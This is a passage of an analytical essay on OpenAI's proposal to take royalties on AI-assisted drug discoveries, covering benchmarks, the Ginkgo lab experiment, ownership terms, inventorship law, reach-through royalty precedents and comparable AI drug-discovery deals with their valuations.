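where c is the price of the alternative, p₀ the chance of success with it, p₁ the chance of success with OpenAI's system, and V the value of a success to the drug maker. Suppose a success is worth $1 billion, and a rival offers a search for $10 million in cash with a 10% chance of success. If OpenAI's system offers an 11% chance, the drug maker should pay OpenAI at most $20 million on average. That would be a royalty worth about $182 million if the drug succeeds. With no alternative at all, the limit would be $110 million on average, so a slightly worse competitor wipes out most of OpenAI's bargaining power.

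Under the same formula, though, a lead of one percentage point doubles what OpenAI can charge in this example, from $10 million to $20 million. So a small but reliable lead in finding drugs would be worth a lot, if OpenAI could prove that it had one.

Public tests from the first half of 2026 don't show OpenAI with much of a lead. *Can AI Agents Do the Work of Drug Discovery?* (Siegel, 2026) describes a benchmark of 82 problems written by drug-discovery experts, covering work such as searching patents and calculating chemical properties. The best agents solved about half. They all came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and scored within a few points of one another, while agents from other companies did much worse. On *TxBench-PP* (2026), which covers decisions about how drugs behave before human trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed 59.3% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 55.3%.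 With 300 attempts per model, the confidence intervals overlap heavily.

All three companies have since released stronger models, so the ranking may have changed. A customer choosing a partner for a ten-year drug project can't count on any of them staying ahead for long.

Siegel's results also suggest that customers supply much of what makes the AI useful. When experts gave the agents a step-by-step plan without the answer, scores on some tasks rose from zero to perfect or nearly perfect. Some agents gained as much as 17 points from a change of harness, the software that controls the model's tools and how long it keeps working. A drug maker with good scientists could get more out of a second-best model than a poorly run company gets out of the best one. Its scientists might also reasonably object to giving OpenAI a share of what their plan made possible.

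Drug makers have alternatives besides general-purpose models. They can train smaller models on their own unpublished measurements, and older machine-learning methods still usually beat language models at predicting a compound's activity from its structure. Free protein-design software also exists. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the company's models bind to five targets. Anthropic's Claude models, using open-source tools, can also design proteins that bind to chosen targets.

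A drug maker's most convenient alternative to a royalty deal with OpenAI may be to pay for its models by the token. GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised model for the life sciences, costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, according to *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. At that price, $10 million buys 400 billion output tokens, so a company with the money can run a very large search without giving OpenAI a share of its drug sales.

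A royalty makes more sense for the billion-dollar searches that Altman imagined. For those, OpenAI's bargaining power would come as much from its computers and its willingness to wait for payment as from the quality of its models. But the drug maker would still need convincing that so much computing finds a better drug, and nobody has yet shown that it does.

### The Ginkgo experiment

The day after Albergotti's column appeared, OpenAI published evidence that its models could do useful work in a real laboratory. *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a project with Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs a robotic laboratory in Boston that customers can control remotely. The project aimed to make protein more cheaply with a method that uses the machinery from inside cells without growing the cells. Researchers use the method to produce and test proteins quickly.

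In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-5 designed batches of chemical mixtures and software checked that robots could make them. The robots mixed the ingredients in plates with 384 tiny wells, let the reactions run and measured how much protein each one produced, using a test protein that glows green and is easy to measure. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next batch. The system tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months.

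The ingredients for the best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. This excludes the cost of the robots and of running GPT-5. Smith and colleagues took the $698 from the earlier paper and used the same ingredient prices where they could, but they compared their mixture with a published result, not with a parallel search by people or an ordinary optimisation program.

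The 40% saving arises because a litre of the new mixture costs about 23% less than a litre of the old one and yields 27% more protein. The cell extract and the DNA that encodes the protein made up more than 90% of the old recipe's cost. The experiment's standard protocol used less of both and kept those amounts the same in nearly every reaction, so most of the saving per litre came from the way people set up the experiment. GPT-5 contributed by finding mixtures that made more protein with less of these expensive ingredients.

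Even the extra protein was not all due to GPT-5. After the third round, the researchers switched to a different DNA design and improved the preparation of the cell extract. At about the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper containing the old recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but the experiment can't show how much each change contributed. However, GPT-5 was not just copying the old recipe, because it had suggested several of that recipe's important cheap ingredients before it saw the paper.

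Michael Jewett, whose Stanford laboratory produced the old recipe, called the result "a pretty big deal", according to Scientific American. But it may not carry over to other proteins. Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, and it made detectable amounts of nine.

The experiment is strongest as a reply to Albergotti's point about sparse data. It produced almost 150,000 measurements in six months, and a similar system could collect data on toxicity or on how compounds affect cells. But making a test protein cheaply doesn't show that a drug helps patients. Neither does the later work described in OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026), in which GPT-5.4 helped improve a reaction used in medicinal chemistry, raising yields for over 80% of the starting materials tested. These advances could make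 the years before phase 1 shorter and cheaper, but they don't address the failures in phase 2.

### What GPT-Rosalind can do

OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind in April 2026 for researchers in fields such as biochemistry and genomics, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). In June, OpenAI published scores for an updated version and for GPT-5.5, its general-purpose model at the time, in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026) and *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026).

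| Test | Subject | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Realistic research tasks | 36.1% | 25.7% |
| MedChemBench (June) | Medicinal chemistry | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Long analyses of genetic data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Help with laboratory procedures | 63.2% | 55.8% |

The specialised model outscored OpenAI's ordinary model on all four tests, but by less than three points in chemistry and genetics. That makes it harder to charge a royalty for the specialised model, because a customer could get nearly the same scores on those two tests from the ordinary one.

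LifeSciBench is the most informative of the four. It has 750 tasks written by 173 scientists with industry experience, and a model passes a task by earning at least 70% of the available marks. GPT-Rosalind did well on "translation", which means connecting laboratory evidence to what might happen in patients. It passed 57.7% of those tasks, against 36.8% for GPT-5.5. Drug makers need similar judgement before they commit to a trial. But GPT-Rosalind passed only 14.8% of tasks that required a numerical answer and 28.1% of those that came with files or web links, as real projects do. OpenAI says that a good score does not directly measure the effect on research.

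Progress since then has been fast. In November, OpenAI released a new MedChemBench with 99 problems from published drug research, described in *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* Its scores can't be compared with those from June. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's MedChemBench Tests Whether AI Can Really Reason Through Drug Discovery* that the general-purpose model GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the available credit, compared with 58.2% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

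Most of the remaining difficulty is in choosing compounds. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 95.4% of the credit for reconstructing molecular structures, but only 50.4% for ranking and selecting compounds and 47.0% for predicting numerical properties. In one problem, models had to choose between a compound that blocks its target at a lower dose and one that enters cells more easily and lasts longer. Drug makers would pay most for good judgement on questions like this. The scores may understate what the models could do in a real project, because they worked without tools or new experiments. The scores may also overstate it, because the models may have seen some of the published answers in training.

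None of these tests covers the problem behind most phase 2 failures, which is whether the target matters in the disease. A project from October comes closer, in which scientists disrupted 1,947 disease-linked genes in mouse brains and measured what happened in about 7.7 million cells. Nearly 2,000 GPT-Rosalind agents then went through the results in 32 minutes and suggested biological explanations, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). If these explanations hold up in the laboratory, they could point to better targets, which should mean fewer phase 2 failures. Proving that would take years of trials, and an explanation that holds in mice may fail in people.

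### Orchestra Bio and the work after discovery

OpenAI has also moved into the later stages of drug development. In October 2026 it bought Orchestra Bio, a startup whose AI agents monitor studies, track development timelines and look for possible delays, for an undisclosed price (Mills, 2026, *OpenAI acquires biotech startup as AI race moves into drug development*). OpenAI is adding the startup's team and technology to Rosalind.

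This is OpenAI's most direct answer to the claim that trials are the bottleneck. Albergotti accepted that AI could help run trials but dismissed the benefit as marginal. In its lobbying, OpenAI has cited an estimate that AI tools could shorten the clinical phases by more than 20%, according to Axios. The estimate is not specific to Orchestra, but a 20% cut would save about two of the 10.8 years that an average cancer drug spends in trials. Patents expire on a fixed date, apart from some extensions, so a drug that reaches the market two years earlier can have up to two more years of protected sales. For a drug that sells $1 billion a year, that could add up to $2 billion in sales.

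Even so, spotting delays doesn't make a drug more likely to work. If a company finishes a phase 2 trial six months early and learns that its target was wrong, it has saved some money but has no drug to sell.

Orchestra's product also gives OpenAI a weaker claim to a royalty than drug discovery does, because project-management software is much closer to Microsoft Word than to a system that designs molecules. OpenAI has competition here too. Anthropic bought its own biotech startup, Coefficient Bio, in April for roughly $400 million, according to Mills, and launched a research platform called Claude Science in June. A drug maker that wants help running its trials can pay for it by subscription, long before anyone knows whether the drug will sell.

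## Who owns a discovery made with AI

Some customers object to the proposal on principle. A drug maker that finds a molecule with OpenAI's models has usually chosen the target, supplied its own data and made the compound, and it will pay for the trials. When Friar's remarks spread in January 2026, many people felt that such a discovery belonged entirely to the customer and that a share for OpenAI would be a tax on it.

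### The reaction and OpenAI's replies

Infinity Compliance's *A finder's fee for success you found yourself* quotes Saad Naja, founder of the AI company PiP World, who complained on X that customers would pay OpenAI for a subscription and then be "giving them a finder's fee for our own work". The article also asks whether OpenAI would help customers whose projects failed, since it wanted a share when they succeeded.

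Users of the technology forum Hacker News were just as hostile in a January thread titled *OpenAI to Take a Percentage from Customer AI-Assisted R&D Outcomes*, posted by jpster. An anonymous commenter who claimed experience on the pharmaceutical side recalled technology companies that had insisted on a share of discovery revenue: "Nothing has ever killed discussions so quickly." Another jokingly asked for a cut for supplying training data, but the argument does apply to scientists. OpenAI's models learned much of their biology from other people's published work, so if helping with a discovery were enough to earn a share of the sales, those scientists would have a claim too.

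Whether "tax" is a fair word depends on the deal. If OpenAI added a royalty to its normal charges for every customer, drug makers could reasonably call it a tax. In Altman's version, the royalty pays for financing that the customer can turn down. OpenAI would also share the computing costs of failed projects.

Kevin Weil, who led the OpenAI for Science division, replied to the critics on X later in January. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*, he said Friar had been referring to large organisations' interest in licensing or IP-based partnerships. OpenAI was open to such arrangements, but "that's not something we're doing today". Any future deal would be a bespoke agreement with a company and "not something that would impact individual users".

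At the Cisco conference on 3 February, Altman gave a similar assurance about ordinary paying customers. According to UNN's paraphrase, those who use the API for standard tasks would owe no extra fee and would remain the sole owners of what they develop.

A biotech with 20 employees is neither an individual user nor a large organisation, so Weil's reply leaves its position unclear. Altman's assurance covers it, as long as it buys tokens in the ordinary way. Weil's account of who wants these deals is a little surprising, because large organisations need OpenAI's money least.

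In *OpenAI's real IP play*, a City AM column from late January, Paul Armstrong agreed that OpenAI was not seeking a share of everyday work. He expected value sharing to come through partnerships where it would be "explicit, negotiated, and contractual". But he warned that terms of service change, and that a company whose research depends on OpenAI's models may find it hard to leave when they do.

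### What OpenAI's terms give the customer

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals and took effect on 1 January, users "own the Output". OpenAI also assigns to them "all our right, title, and interest, if any, in and to Output". The words "if any" mean that OpenAI is giving up whatever rights it might have, without claiming that it had any. The business agreement, which covers the API and ChatGPT Enterprise, contains nearly the same sentence, according to the August 2026 copy on the *OpenAI Business Terms* page of ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

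A customer who owns output describing a molecule still has to apply for a patent to get exclusive rights to the molecule. OpenAI warns individual users that other people may receive similar output, and its assignment of output to a user doesn't cover what other people receive. Two researchers could therefore get the same molecule from the same model and each own their copy of the output. In the United States, the first to file would usually have the better claim to a patent.

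OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November, add another exception. Neither the user nor OpenAI owns information that ChatGPT retrieves from another company's app, such as a chemical database. The same terms promise API customers protection if OpenAI's output infringes someone else's intellectual property, but this does not apply if the customer modifies the output or combines it with other companies' products. Almost every drug project would do one or the other. The customer therefore owns the discovery and bears most of the legal risk, which strengthens its case for keeping the income.

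A company can own a patent outright and still owe someone a royalty, such as 2% of sales. Ordinary customers owe OpenAI no royalty because they never agreed to pay one. Neither the consumer terms nor the service terms mention a share of discoveries. Under the consumer terms, those terms and any service-specific terms are the entire agreement, so Friar's post doesn't change what an individual user owes.

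OpenAI could try to add a royalty to its standard terms. It can make changes to the consumer terms that seriously disadvantage users if it gives 30 days' notice, and anyone who disagrees has to stop using the service. But a new clause would be hard to apply to output that OpenAI had already assigned to its users. It would also be hard to enforce, because OpenAI would have to find out that a drug on the market began as a ChatGPT conversation years earlier. Standard terms also can't settle which molecules the royalty covers or who pays for the compute, so OpenAI and the user would have to negotiate those points in a separate contract, as Weil said.

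### Inventors, owners and creditors

An AI model cannot be an inventor under US law. The leading case is *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had named his AI system DABUS as the sole inventor on two patent applications. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, ruled against him because the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which the court held means a human being. Thaler maintained that no human had contributed, so the court did not have to decide how much help a human inventor may get from AI.

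In February 2024, the US Patent and Trademark Office told examiners to use the Pannu factors to decide whether a person who used AI counts as an inventor. The factors come from a 1998 case, and courts use them to decide whether several people are joint inventors. The office withdrew this guidance in November 2025. Its *Revised inventorship guidance for AI-assisted inventions* (2025) applies the same legal standard to all inventions, with or without AI. According to Goodwin's *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), examiners now use the Pannu factors only when more than one human is involved. For one person working with AI, they ask whether that person conceived the invention, which Sterne Kessler's *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* describes as forming "a definite and complete idea" of it.

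The Patent Office compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and software, as Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) notes. This comparison favors OpenAI's customers, because the maker of a microscope gets no share of the patents on discoveries made with it.

Unlike a microscope, however, an AI model can propose a molecule. Suppose a chemist asks a model for a compound that blocks a certain protein, and it produces a structure that nobody has drawn before. She had the goal in mind but not the molecule. Mondaq's *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* advises applicants to make sure that at least one human conceived each element of the claimed invention. If she copied the structure straight into a patent application, a competitor could argue that the patent is invalid. If she picked it from 50 suggestions, changed part of it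 and worked out how to make it, her claim to be the inventor would be much stronger. The USPTO's guidance doesn't change the law that courts apply, so a competitor could raise the issue in court even after an examiner had approved the patent.

A drug without a valid patent may face cheap copies sooner, which matters to anyone with a share of its sales. But OpenAI can have a share without inventing the drug or owning any part of the patent. The inventor is the person who conceived the drug, and the patent usually belongs to the inventor's employer, because employment contracts normally transfer inventions to the company. A royalty is a debt that the company has agreed to pay, and it can agree to pay one to a bank, a charity or an AI supplier.

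Co-owning the patent would be a poor way for OpenAI to get paid. Unless the co-owners of a US patent agree otherwise, each can use or license it without the others' consent and without sharing the proceeds. OpenAI could therefore license the patent to one of the drug maker's competitors, but it would have no right to a share of the drug maker's own sales.

OpenAI could become a part-owner of a drug patent by accident. In a bespoke partnership, its scientists might work alongside the customer's chemists. If an OpenAI scientist helped to conceive the molecule, that scientist would be a joint inventor, and OpenAI would probably own the scientist's share of the patent. A sensible customer would ask OpenAI to sign over any such share in advance.

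A purely contractual claim can be wiped out in bankruptcy, though. In 2001, a company that is now part of Sanofi sold the drug Acthar Gel for $100,000 plus a permanent royalty of 1% on annual sales above $10 million. The drug's later owner, Mallinckrodt, went bankrupt, and in 2024 a US appeals court held that it could keep selling the drug without paying the royalty. OpenAI would face the same risk with small biotechs, the customers most likely to need its money and most likely to go bankrupt. It could protect itself by taking the patent as collateral. The licence to the drug that Friar mentioned at Davos might also protect it better than a promise of payment alone.

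### The dispute over reach-through royalties

Biologists had a similar argument in the 1990s about research tools such as engineered mice, cell lines and tests for screening compounds. Some owners wanted a reach-through royalty, a percentage of the sales of any product researchers found with the tool, even though the tool was not part of the product. Others wanted a licence to future discoveries, or an option to buy one. The best-known example was DuPont, which controlled the patents on OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer, and on Cre-lox, a method for altering genes in chosen tissues. DuPont sought rights in discoveries scientists made with them.

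In a 1998 article in *Science*, the law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg explained the appeal of royalties on discoveries made with a research tool. Researchers with little money could use the tool immediately and pay only if it led to something valuable, which is essentially Altman's argument about compute. But Heller and Eisenberg worried about many tool owners making the same demand. A single drug might depend on a dozen tools, and the combined claims could make it unprofitable to develop.

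The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, sided with the researchers. In 1998 it reached an agreement with DuPont that let its own scientists and the non-profit institutions it funds use Cre-lox for non-commercial research without reach-through claims. A similar agreement on OncoMouse followed. In guidelines published in December 1999, the NIH called reach-through royalties inappropriate when institutions share NIH-funded tools with non-profit researchers. The guidelines don't apply to a private deal between OpenAI and a drug company.

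Tool owners who relied on patents alone did badly in court. Housey Pharmaceuticals accused Bayer of infringing its patents on a drug-screening method by using the method abroad and bringing the results into the United States. American law restricts imports of products made by a patented process. In 2003 the Federal Circuit ruled that this covers only physical goods, and that a drug is not "made by" the screening method that identified it. The following year, the same court rejected the University of Rochester's claim against the makers of the painkiller Celebrex, because the university had patented a way of treating patients by blocking the enzyme COX-2 without describing a compound that would do it.

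Tool owners with a signed contract have done better. Bayer had also argued that Housey misused its patents by seeking royalties on drug sales. A Delaware trial court disagreed in 2002, because Housey had not made those royalties a condition of getting a licence. Under the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in *Zenith Radio v. Hazeltine*, a patent owner may not use its patent to force customers to pay royalties on products that don't use the invention, but both sides may agree to calculate the price that way if it suits them.

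The closest precedent for OpenAI's proposal is probably *Ares Trading v. Dyax* (2024). Dyax used a patented laboratory technique to find antibodies for Ares, which developed one of them into the cancer drug Bavencio and owed Dyax a royalty on its sales. Ares argued that it should not have to keep paying after the patents on the technique expired. A federal appeals court held that Ares still owed the royalty under its contract with Dyax, because selling Bavencio did not involve using the expired patents.

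### One molecule and three AI models

A contract can still fail if it doesn't make clear which drugs it covers. Suppose OpenAI runs a search for a biotech in return for 2% of sales. Its model proposes compound A, which blocks the target, but the liver breaks it down too quickly. A second company's model, which the biotech pays for by the token, suggests replacing a ring of atoms at one end of the molecule. The result, compound B, lasts longer. A third model, which is free, predicts that B could disturb the heart's rhythm, so the biotech's chemists redesign a side chain to make compound C, which passes its trials and brings in $1 billion a year in sales.

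Nobody can work out OpenAI's fair share from the science. If the three models and the chemists were all essential to discovering compound C, each of the four could be credited with the full $1 billion. That adds up to $4 billion, not counting the people who ran the trials. The contract therefore has to set OpenAI's share by a rule that both sides can check, rather than by credit for the discovery.

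The most important part of the rule is the list of covered molecules. The table shows what OpenAI would receive each year under different definitions. Compound D, which the chemists discovered without OpenAI's help, is another drug for the same target and has $1 billion in annual sales.

| Molecules covered by the contract | Royalty on C | Royalty on D |
|---|---|---|
| Only the exact molecules in OpenAI's output | None | None |
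| Those molecules and any others with the same core structure | $20 million | None |
| Every drug the biotech sells for that target | $20 million | $20 million |

Under the narrowest definition of a discovery made with AI, the biotech could change one atom and owe nothing. The broadest definition is easy to enforce, but it charges the biotech for work that OpenAI had no part in, which is what critics mean by a tax. It would be fairer if the contract listed and exempted the compounds the biotech already had when it signed, but the royalty would still apply to anything its chemists later found on their own.

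The middle definition seems the most reasonable, but what it covers depends on what counts as the core. If the core drawn in the contract includes the ring that the second company's model replaced, C is not covered. Chemists can deal with this by drawing the structure and marking which parts may vary, as they do in patents. They would have to do this soon after the search, before anyone knows which changes will matter.

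The biotech and OpenAI would also need records of what the model produced and when. OpenAI has logs if the search ran on its computers, but it can't see any other models the biotech used or the biotech's laboratory notebooks. A dated list of proposed compounds, signed by both sides at the end of the search, would prevent most arguments about where compound A came from.

If the royalty depended on how much the AI had contributed, invention records could cause disputes. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) advises companies to document the human contribution to their inventions. The biotech would want to show that its chemists had the important ideas, both to protect its patent and to reduce its royalty. OpenAI would want to show that those ideas came from the model, but if it succeeded, it might help a competitor overturn the patent and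 destroy the sales it was trying to share. If the contract instead lists the structures covered by the royalty, OpenAI can collect without proving who had the idea.

OpenAI would also need audit rights. An accountant could check the sales figures, and an independent chemist could compare the structure of a new drug with the covered molecules without showing OpenAI the biotech's other projects. The audits would have to last as long as the royalty and cover any company that bought or licensed the drug. Otherwise the biotech could sell compound C to a larger company, and OpenAI might have no claim on the buyer.

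If the second AI company had also negotiated a 2% royalty, the biotech would owe the two companies a total of $40 million a year, which is the problem Heller and Eisenberg described. Drug licences often include a stacking clause, which lowers the rate when the developer owes royalties to others. If both contracts capped the total at 2% and split it evenly, each AI company would receive $10 million a year. OpenAI might refuse such a clause because its income would then depend on which other models the biotech used.

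Drug makers also keep changing a product after the first approval. The biotech might sell C as a monthly injection, test it against a second disease or combine it with another medicine in one pill. A new form or use of the same molecule is easy to cover, but the combination pill needs a formula to decide how much of its price counts as sales of C. A replacement drug is even harder to cover. If the chemists use ten years of patient data on C to design a better compound with a different core, OpenAI gets nothing under the middle definition, even though the project began with C.

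## What other suppliers of drug discovery are paid

Drug makers already agree to pay royalties to companies that help them discover drugs, including several AI companies. But these suppliers usually contribute more than access to a model. They design the molecule, bring data that nobody else has, or apply a specialised method, as Dyax did when it found the antibody in Bavencio. Financiers can also buy royalties for cash.

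Recent contracts mostly fit this pattern. A drug maker that hires an AI company usually pays it at signing, whereas Altman suggested that OpenAI would cover costs and wait to be paid.

### Contracts with AI companies

Isomorphic Labs, an Alphabet subsidiary that designs drugs with AI, signed its first two partnerships in January 2024. Eli Lilly agreed to pay $45 million upfront for help in finding small molecules (ordinary chemical compounds) for several targets. Lilly could also owe up to $1.7 billion in milestone payments and a royalty of up to "low double digits" on net sales, according to Isomorphic Labs (2024). Novartis agreed to pay $37.5 million upfront plus research costs for work on three targets, and could owe royalties in addition to up to $1.2 billion in milestone payments, according to Maginative's *Isomorphic Labs Partners with Eli Lilly and Novartis*. A year later, Novartis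 added up to three more programmes on the same financial terms, according to Isomorphic Labs (2025).

Demis Hassabis, who runs Isomorphic, listed "access to massive computing power" among the things the company would bring to Lilly. OpenAI could offer that too, but Isomorphic also takes on the job of finding the molecules, which a drug maker that buys tokens from OpenAI has to do itself.

Recursion, an American AI drug company with large automated laboratories, supplies scarce data as well as molecules. For Roche and its subsidiary Genentech, it grew more than a trillion human neurons from stem cells, switched off genes across the whole genome in some of them, and mapped the effects. The partners then tested the map's predictions in the laboratory. In August 2026, Genentech took up its option on the first neuroscience target, and Recursion will help design a molecule for it, according to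 Recursion (2026).

Roche and Genentech paid Recursion $150 million upfront under their original December 2021 deal. Sanofi paid Exscientia $100 million upfront in January 2022 to design small molecules. Exscientia merged with Recursion in 2024.

Insilico Medicine licensed its AI software to Lilly in 2023, agreed a research collaboration with it in November 2025 and licensed drugs to it in 2026 (*Big Pharma Bets Big on AI*). The research deal was worth over $100 million, including an upfront payment, milestone payments and tiered royalties, according to BioPharma Boardroom's *Insilico Deepens Partnership with Eli Lilly to Advance AI-Designed Therapeutics* (2025). In the 2026 deal, Lilly gets exclusive worldwide rights to a group of oral drugs that have not yet entered human trials, and the companies will work together on targets Lilly chooses. Insilico puts the upfront payment at $115 million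 and the total at about $2.75 billion, plus royalties. The drugs probably account for much of the increase, although Lilly also had three years to find out whether Insilico's methods worked.

Chai Discovery's product is closest to OpenAI's. Lilly uses Chai's software to design biologic drugs, such as antibodies, and Chai is building a model for Lilly's exclusive use, trained on Lilly's data, according to The Pharma Letter's *Chai Discovery enters AI collaboration with Eli Lilly* (2026). Matthew McPartlon, one of Chai's founders, calls Chai "technically a software company" in Sequoia Capital's *Chai Discovery’s Bitter Lesson*. Lilly and Chai did not disclose the deal's financial terms, according to IntuitionLabs, so outsiders can't tell whether Chai will get a royalty.

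Deals for software alone have been rare in drug discovery. Latent Space's *The BioAI Phase Shift* explains that a startup needs promising drug targets to prove that its tool works. Once it has them, raising money for its own drug or selling the rights to one target is easier than persuading many drug makers to trust the tool on all their projects. According to the article, this changed in January 2026 because the tools had become good enough for drug designers to trust. Chai has since signed deals with Novartis and the biotech company argenx and expanded its work with Lilly. OpenAI has invested in Chai, so it may already profit from drug discovery through its shares.

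| Deal | What the drug maker gets | Upfront | Maximum milestones | Royalty on sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic and Lilly | Small molecules for several targets | $45 million | $1.7 billion | Up to low double digits |
| Isomorphic and Novartis (original deal) | Small molecules for three targets | $37.5 million | $1.2 billion | Yes, rate undisclosed |
| Recursion and Roche/Genentech | Cell data, targets and small molecules | $150 million | Over $300 million for each of up to 40 programmes | Up to high single digits |
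| Recursion and Sanofi | Small molecules | $100 million | $343 million for each of up to 15 programmes | Double digits |
| Insilico and Lilly (2026) | Preclinical drugs and joint research | $115 million | About $2.6 billion | Yes, rate undisclosed |
| Chai and Lilly | Software and a custom model | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |

### Why the headline totals mislead

Press reports usually lead with the largest sum a supplier could receive, which people in the industry call "biobucks". For example, Bloomberg's *Lilly, Profluent Ink Deal on AI Drugs Worth Up to $2.25 Billion* (2026) describes a gene-editing deal in which Lilly pays the full amount only if the drugs reach certain milestones.

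Latent Space says that typically only 2–5% of a deal's total is paid upfront, but gives no data. The five deals with published terms roughly support this, with three within the range and two below it, though five large, publicised deals can't establish what is typical. The upfront payment was 4.2% of the maximum for Insilico's 2026 deal, 3.0% for Isomorphic's deal with Novartis, 2.6% for its deal with Lilly, about 1.9% for the Sanofi deal and 1.2% for the Roche and Genentech deal. These percentages leave out royalties, which have no maximum.

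The Roche figure is so low because the maximum assumes that the partners start all 40 programmes and every one succeeds. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs* reports that Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan puts the current success rate at 8%. At that rate, about three of the 40 would reach the market.

In the Insilico deal, $2.635 billion of the $2.75 billion total depends on development, regulatory and commercial milestones, so the supplier can count on only a small part of it. Insilico has not said how that money is split among the milestones, so the split, the chances of reaching them and most of the waiting times in this table are assumptions. The 8% chance of approval and the 12-year wait follow Narasimhan's figures.

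| Payment | Amount | Chance of payment | Years until payment | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upfront | $115 million | Certain | 0 | $115 million |
| Early development milestones | $235 million | 40% | 3 | $71 million |
| Approval milestones | $800 million | 8% | 12 | $20 million |
| Sales milestones | $1.6 billion | 2% | 16 | $7 million |

The last column is the risk-adjusted present value, which is the payment multiplied by its probability and then discounted for the delay, here at 10% a year:

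value today = amount × chance ÷ 1.1^years

On these assumptions, the deal is worth about $213 million before royalties, or 8% of the headline total. The upfront payment is more than half of that value, though it makes up only 4% of the headline total. Sales milestones, the largest part of the headline total, add the least value.

Recursion's record over more than four years fits this pattern. By August 2026, it had received $216 million from Roche and Genentech and $134 million from Sanofi. Upfront payments made up $250 million of that $350 million, or about 71%. Across all its partnerships, Recursion had received more than $500 million in upfront and milestone payments by early 2026.

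The milestone payments Recursion has received are small. Sanofi paid $4 million in February 2026 for the fifth milestone in their collaboration. Recursion's total from Roche and Genentech rose from $213 million earlier in the year to $216 million after Genentech exercised its option on the neuroscience target, which suggests the option brought in about $3 million. In October, Recursion disclosed another milestone from Sanofi, according to The Biotech Times' *Recursion raises $200m, reports FAP and cancer trial updates* (2026).

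Isomorphic and Insilico have not published comparable running totals for their deals. None of the drugs from the deals in the table is on the market, so none has earned royalties yet. These contracts show that drug makers will agree to pay an AI company a royalty of 10% or more, but not that such royalties make money.

The upfront payment helps the supplier cover its costs until later payments arrive. Isomorphic's contract with Lilly would give OpenAI $45 million at the start, enough to pay for a $10 million search several times over, whereas under the deal Altman described, OpenAI would have to spend the $10 million before receiving anything.

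### Royalties bought with cash

Altman compared OpenAI to an investor, and investors do buy royalties on drugs, though they usually prefer drugs that are on the market or close to it. In the Biohaven agreement with the buy-out clause, for example, Royalty Pharma paid Biohaven $100 million in June 2018 for a royalty on its migraine drugs. The most advanced of these, rimegepant, had already succeeded in two phase 3 trials. The royalty was 2.1% of annual sales up to $1.5 billion and 1.5% above that. Royalty Pharma had no milestones to wait for and only had to provide the money.

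Rimegepant went on sale in the United States in 2020 as Nurtec, which Pfizer now owns. Its sales in 2024 were about $1.3 billion, and a 2.1% royalty on that is roughly $27 million. At that pace, Royalty Pharma would need almost four years to recover its $100 million, even though it bought the royalty after the riskiest part of development was over.

The same price can be used to estimate what OpenAI should ask for at the discovery stage. Suppose rimegepant had a 90% chance of approval in 2018 and was two years from the market. A drug at the start of development has an 8% chance and is 12 years away. If both drugs would have the same sales and investors want 10% a year, $10 million of compute should buy a royalty of

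0.21% × (90 ÷ 8) × 1.1^10 ≈ 6%

where 0.21% is what $10 million would have bought in 2018. A 6% royalty is in line with what AI companies negotiate, although they get cash upfront as well. But for $1 billion of compute, the formula gives about 600% of the drug's sales, which is impossible. A search on the scale Altman described would have to produce many drugs, or one that sells far more than Nurtec.

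The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a charity, funded drug discovery in return for royalties on any drugs that resulted. In 2000, it began paying Aurora Biosciences, a company that specialised in rapid screening of compounds, to look for drugs against cystic fibrosis. Vertex bought Aurora the next year, and the foundation kept paying, for a total of about $150 million. Vertex's Kalydeco won approval in 2012, and in 2014 the foundation sold its royalties to Royalty Pharma for $3.3 billion, 22 times what it had invested.

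The Cystic Fibrosis Foundation's deal with Vertex is the best precedent for Altman's version, because an outsider paid for an uncertain search and took a royalty on the result. But people remember the deal because it went so well, and the foundation wanted a treatment whether or not the foundation made money. It also paid in cash, which Vertex could spend on chemists and laboratories, while OpenAI would contribute compute, which helps only with the work a computer can do.

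### Owning the drug instead

An AI company can keep far more of a drug's income by developing the drug itself than by taking a royalty. Suppose a drug would have sales of $1 billion a year for ten years if it succeeded. A 10% royalty would bring in $1 billion in total, while an owner with a 40% profit margin would make $4 billion before development costs. With an 8% chance of success, the royalty is worth $80 million on average and ownership is worth $320 million. If development costs $100 million on average, counting projects that stop early, ownership is still worth $140 million more than the royalty. But the owner has to spend that average of $100 million on each project, and more than nine in ten projects will return nothing.

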